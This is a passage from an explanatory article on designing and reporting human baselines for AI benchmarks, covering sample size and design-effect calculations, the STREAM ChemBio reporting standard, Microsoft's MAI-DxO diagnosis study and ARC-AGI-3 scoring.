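| Free viewing | as long as they liked | after the picture | 75.8% |
| Guided search | as long as they liked | before and after | 81.0% |

Human scores differed by 14 points between the lowest and highest conditions overall, and by 24 points on one of the benchmarks. Of the 20 AI models in the study, 13 beat people who had only a glimpse of the picture, but only six beat people who knew the question and could take their time. A researcher could therefore call seven of the models better or worse than people, depending on which condition served as the baseline.

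People can do better than they did even in the guided search condition. On V\*, a test about small details in large images, the published human score is about 99%, but participants in guided search scored 61%. They could not zoom in, and some details were probably too small to see on their screens. Kang and colleagues recommend guided search as a standard condition for comparing studies, and advise letting people zoom when small details matter.

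Errors in the human baseline matter more when companies test whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A baseline that is too low makes a model look more dangerous than it is, and one that is too high may make a dangerous model seem safe because it scores below the experts.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for these tests after consulting 23 experts. It asks developers who use a human baseline to

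- describe the participants and how the developer recruited them,
- give the human results and explain any differences between the human test and the AI test,
- describe how the developer got people to perform at their best.

Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible, and offer another point of comparison. STREAM covers only what developers report, so a developer could follow it fully and still have a poor baseline, but readers would be able to see why.

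*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checks three reports from spring 2025 against this standard. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model scored higher than the experts on three tests and about the same on the other three.

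One of those comparisons was unequal, however. On a virology test, the experts had to pick out every correct answer to each question, while the model had to choose only one. The format can make a large difference to scores. OpenAI's o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% when choosing one answer, but o3 scored 44% and o1 35% when they had to pick out every correct one. Adding a published human score to a chart is misleading unless people and models took the same test.

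### Wording the claim and finding the people

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model is better than accountants at finding errors in tax returns. It has 200 returns, each with one known error, and a participant succeeds on a return by finding the error.

The company first has to decide which accountants the claim is about. To show that the model beats the average accountant, it needs a sample that represents the profession. To show that the model beats the best accountants in the country, it has to seek them out, because a random sample of 20 will probably not include any of them. A third claim is that the model beats a team, such as an accountant with a reviewer, in which case each team counts as one participant.

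The company should set entry requirements, such as a license and five years of practice, before it recruits, and report how many people it invited, how many agreed and how many finished. It should pay a fee for finishing and a bonus for each error found, so that people who fall behind are less likely to quit than DeepStack's opponents were. A few very easy questions can show whether people are paying attention. Kang and colleagues included eight such checks and accepted online participants who failed no more than two.

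The accountants and the model should get the same tax returns, instructions and answer format. If the model can search the tax code, the accountants should be able to as well. They also need some practice with the software, because developers usually spend a lot of time finding the instructions that work best for their model. Graders should not know which answers came from the model.

Some differences in test conditions are hard to remove. The model may finish a tax return in a minute, and an accountant given only a minute would do very badly. The company can give people a realistic amount of time, such as an hour, and report the difference. As with limits on speed and sight in games, the right conditions depend on what the company wants to show. If it is unsure whether a tool or a time limit matters, it can test some accountants with it and some without.

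### How many experts and how many tasks

The company recruits 20 accountants and randomly divides 200 returns among them, ten each. The model does all 200. As in duplicate play, if the returns happen to be hard, they are hard for both sides.

The accountants find half the errors. If their 200 answers were independent, the standard error of that average would be 0.5/√200, or about 3.5 percentage points. But some accountants are better than others, so the company has to allow for the design effect, as with DeepStack's opponents. With an intraclass correlation of 0.2, it is

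1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8

The 200 answers give as much information about accountants in general as 200/2.8, or about 71, independent answers would, so the standard error is 0.5/√71, or about 5.9 percentage points.

| Experts | Tasks each | Answers | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 71 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 83 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 | 111 | 4.7 |
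| 40 | 10 | 400 | 143 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 167 | 3.9 |

With the same 20 people, even an unlimited number of tasks would leave a standard error of 5 points. Collecting the original 200 answers from 40 people would reduce it to 4.7 points and cost about the same, apart from the extra recruiting and training.

Suppose the model finds 70% of the errors, 20 points more than the accountants. If the model had worked on a separate set of 200 returns, the standard error of that gap would be about 6.7 points. If both worked on the same returns, with a correlation of 0.3 between the model's success and the accountant's on each one, it would fall to about 6.2 points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 32 points. Pairing reduces the standard error less here than in poker or chess, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between accountants. Its main benefit is to ensure that neither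 side has easier returns.

The company can use the same formulas to choose the number of accountants in advance. If each accountant does ten returns, the company needs about 14 accountants for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point gap, and about 55 for the same chance of detecting a 10-point gap. These figures leave out the uncertainty in the model's score, so the real numbers are somewhat higher.

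The 20 accountants should not all do the same ten returns. Using the same returns would make it easier to compare the accountants with one another, but the result would depend heavily on those ten, and a model that happened to be good at them would look better than it is.

### The top scorer is partly lucky

A developer may want to say that its model beat the best of the 20 experts, not just their average. But the highest scorer is usually both good and lucky.

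If all 20 accountants are equally good and have a 50% chance of finding each error, the top scorer will still find about 7.9 errors out of ten on average. Taken at face value, that score would mean that the best accountant finds 79% of errors, when everyone's true rate is 50%.

Real accountants differ in skill, so the top score also contains some information. Suppose their true success rates follow a beta distribution, a common way to describe how probabilities vary between people, with an average of 50% and the intraclass correlation of 0.2 from above. After someone finds x errors in ten returns, the best estimate of that person's true rate is

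(x + 2) / 14

This is the same as adding four imaginary returns, two of them successful, to the person's record. An accountant who finds nine out of ten errors probably has a true rate of about 79%, not 90%. On average, the top scorer among the 20 gets about 94% and has a true rate of about 82%.

A model with a true rate of 88% would therefore be better than this accountant but would probably look worse. As with the two-stage test for games, the company can use the first round only to choose, say, the top five accountants, and then score them on 40 new returns each. Even so, the best five of 20 accountants may be far from the best in the profession, so the company should report how it found them.

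### Fixing the analysis in advance

Before the test starts, the company should write down its main comparison, the number of accountants, the method for calculating the interval, and how it will handle people who drop out or skip a return. If it wants the option to stop early, it also needs a stopping rule and intervals that allow for repeated checks. It should choose which version of the model to test in advance, because testing ten versions and reporting the best favors a lucky result, just as picking the top accountant does.

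A dated public copy of this plan lets others check that the company followed it. STREAM asks developers to state what evidence would have proved their conclusions wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined described such evidence.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

A Microsoft study of medical diagnosis shows how much depends on what the people in a baseline are allowed to use. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. A doctor or an AI reads a few sentences about a patient, asks questions and orders tests, and then gives one diagnosis. One language model supplies the answers from the full case file, and another judges the diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, got 80% of the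 cases right in one configuration and 85.5% in its most accurate one.

The human baseline was 21 doctors in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years of experience. All were generalists, and 17 worked in primary care. They made 764 diagnoses on the 56 most recent cases and got 19.9% right. The best doctor got 41% right.

Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other outside resource, because the original cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. But doctors normally look things up, and Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the study had taken away textbooks, colleagues and other core resources of medical practice.

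The version published in *Science* in October 2026 tested this objection. According to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026), generalists got 22% of the cases right without reference materials and 36% when they could consult textbooks and online references, while MAI-DxO got 83%. The ban on references had therefore made doctors look worse, but lifting it closed only 14 points of the 61-point gap.

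Carvalho and colleagues also considered 21 doctors too few for broad conclusions, but the sample was large enough to show that the AI did better than generalists like these on cases like these. The doctors' scores in the preprint averaged about 20% and none was above 41%, so their standard deviation can't have been more than about 21 points. With 21 doctors, the standard error of the average is then below 5 points, even if each doctor's answers are strongly correlated. The 60-point gap between the AI and the doctors is more than ten times that.

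It can't show much about other doctors, though. According to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), TechCrunch pointed out that specialists or teams handle such difficult cases in real hospitals. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that no single doctor could be expected to master all these cases, and ask whether evaluators should compare AI with individual doctors or with whole teams. They nevertheless title that part of their discussion "Explaining superhuman performance". Under the strict definition, the evidence supports the narrower claim that the AI beat individual generalists.

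The comparison with a team is especially important because MAI-DxO imitates one. A single language model plays five roles, including one for listing likely diseases and one for arguing against the leading diagnosis. A fairer human counterpart would be a generalist who can consult specialists. If such teams diagnosed 65% of the cases correctly, testing about 16 teams on ten cases each would give an 80% chance of detecting the AI's lead, under the same assumptions as in the tax example.

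The choice of cases also limits the claim. The journal picks unusual, instructive cases, and none of the patients turns out to be healthy, so the preprint could not measure how often the AI finds a disease that isn't there. The *Science* study added cases from American emergency departments, where MAI-DxO got 80% right and doctors got 47%, a large gap but smaller than on the journal's cases. Microsoft is also starting a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

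The AI and the doctors in the preprint also worked on different sets of cases, since the AI's headline score covers all 304 and the doctors saw only 56. This did not matter much, because the AI did at least as well when Nori and colleagues scored it on the 56 cases alone. Scoring both sides on the same cases would have made this check unnecessary.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well a player can work out an unfamiliar game. It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover what the controls do and what the goal is. Human players could solve all of the games at launch, while leading AI models scored below 1%.

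To set a human baseline for this test, the foundation had people play each game for the first time and counted their actions. A program that completes a level gets a score based on how its action count compares with a human reference. Under the rule at launch, the reference was the second-best first-time player, and the score was that player's action count divided by the program's, squared. If the person needed 20 actions and the program needed 40, the program got (20/40)², or 25%, for that level.

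Under the launch rule, a program could score 70% by solving every level but taking about 19% more actions than the human reference on each, or by matching the reference on most levels and failing the others. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that the program solved 70% of the games, and readers also need the number of levels solved to tell these cases apart.

The same model can get very different scores depending on the setup, which is the software that connects it to the game. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. The setup determines how the model receives the state of the game, how much it can remember of its earlier moves and reasoning, and which tools it can use. A model that loses track of what it has already tried will waste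 actions, even if it could have worked out the game with better notes.

Whether 100% is a fair comparison with people depends on what the adaptation added. Letting the model keep its notes between moves gives it something every human player already has. Hints about the kind of puzzles in the test would give it an advantage over the people in the baseline, who had none. The standard setup is better for comparing models because each gets the same software, while a well-adapted one better shows what a particular model can do. Testers should publish both scores and describe the adaptation, just as Microsoft reported doctors' results with and without references.

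Neither score measures how far a program is ahead of people, because both are capped at 100%. Since the reference is a first-time player, even a perfect score doesn't show how the program compares with people who have practiced. This baseline is reasonable for testing how well a program learns something new, but poor for claims about the best human players, as the Atari tester showed.

### Cost, and baselines that go out of date

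Good baselines are expensive. The 764 diagnoses in Microsoft's preprint took about 150 hours of doctors' time. If the 55 accountants in the tax example each completed ten half-hour returns, the work would take 275 hours and cost $27,500 at $100 an hour. If each task took a full working day, it would cost $440,000. Experts in fields such as virology are also scarce, and many have more important work to do.

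It makes sense to spend more on human baselines where the answer is uncertain. If a model is 40 points ahead of a small first group of experts, a larger group is unlikely to change the conclusion, as long as the first group represents the people the claim is about. If the gap is 5 points, there may be no affordable study that could settle the question, and the developer can say that the model is about as good as the experts. Researchers can also share the cost by publishing each person's answers and the test conditions, as Kang and colleagues plan to do, so that others can test new models on the same tasks without recruiting anyone.

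Cost is a weaker excuse for poor reporting, because it costs almost nothing to state how many people took part, how long they had and what they could look up. Most of the reports in the audit by Kang and colleagues left out at least some of this information.

A human baseline can still be used after new models come out, even though a careful study of people can take a year and new models appear every few months. Testers can run a new model on the old tasks, as long as those tasks have not leaked into its training data. Nori and colleagues kept the 56 newest cases hidden from their developers for this reason. Those cases have now been in use for more than a year, so a test of a new model would need newer cases and a new group of doctors to attempt them.

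Human baselines go out of date faster when people change how they work. Nori and colleagues barred doctors from using language models because they wanted to measure what doctors could do on their own. The result compares AI with unaided doctors, so it becomes less relevant to medical practice as more doctors consult AI. A hospital deciding whether to buy such a system needs to know how well doctors perform with it, how well they perform with the tools they already have, and how well the system performs alone. Testers should therefore report the date of the study and the tools people used, and measure again when either no longer fits the people the claim is about.
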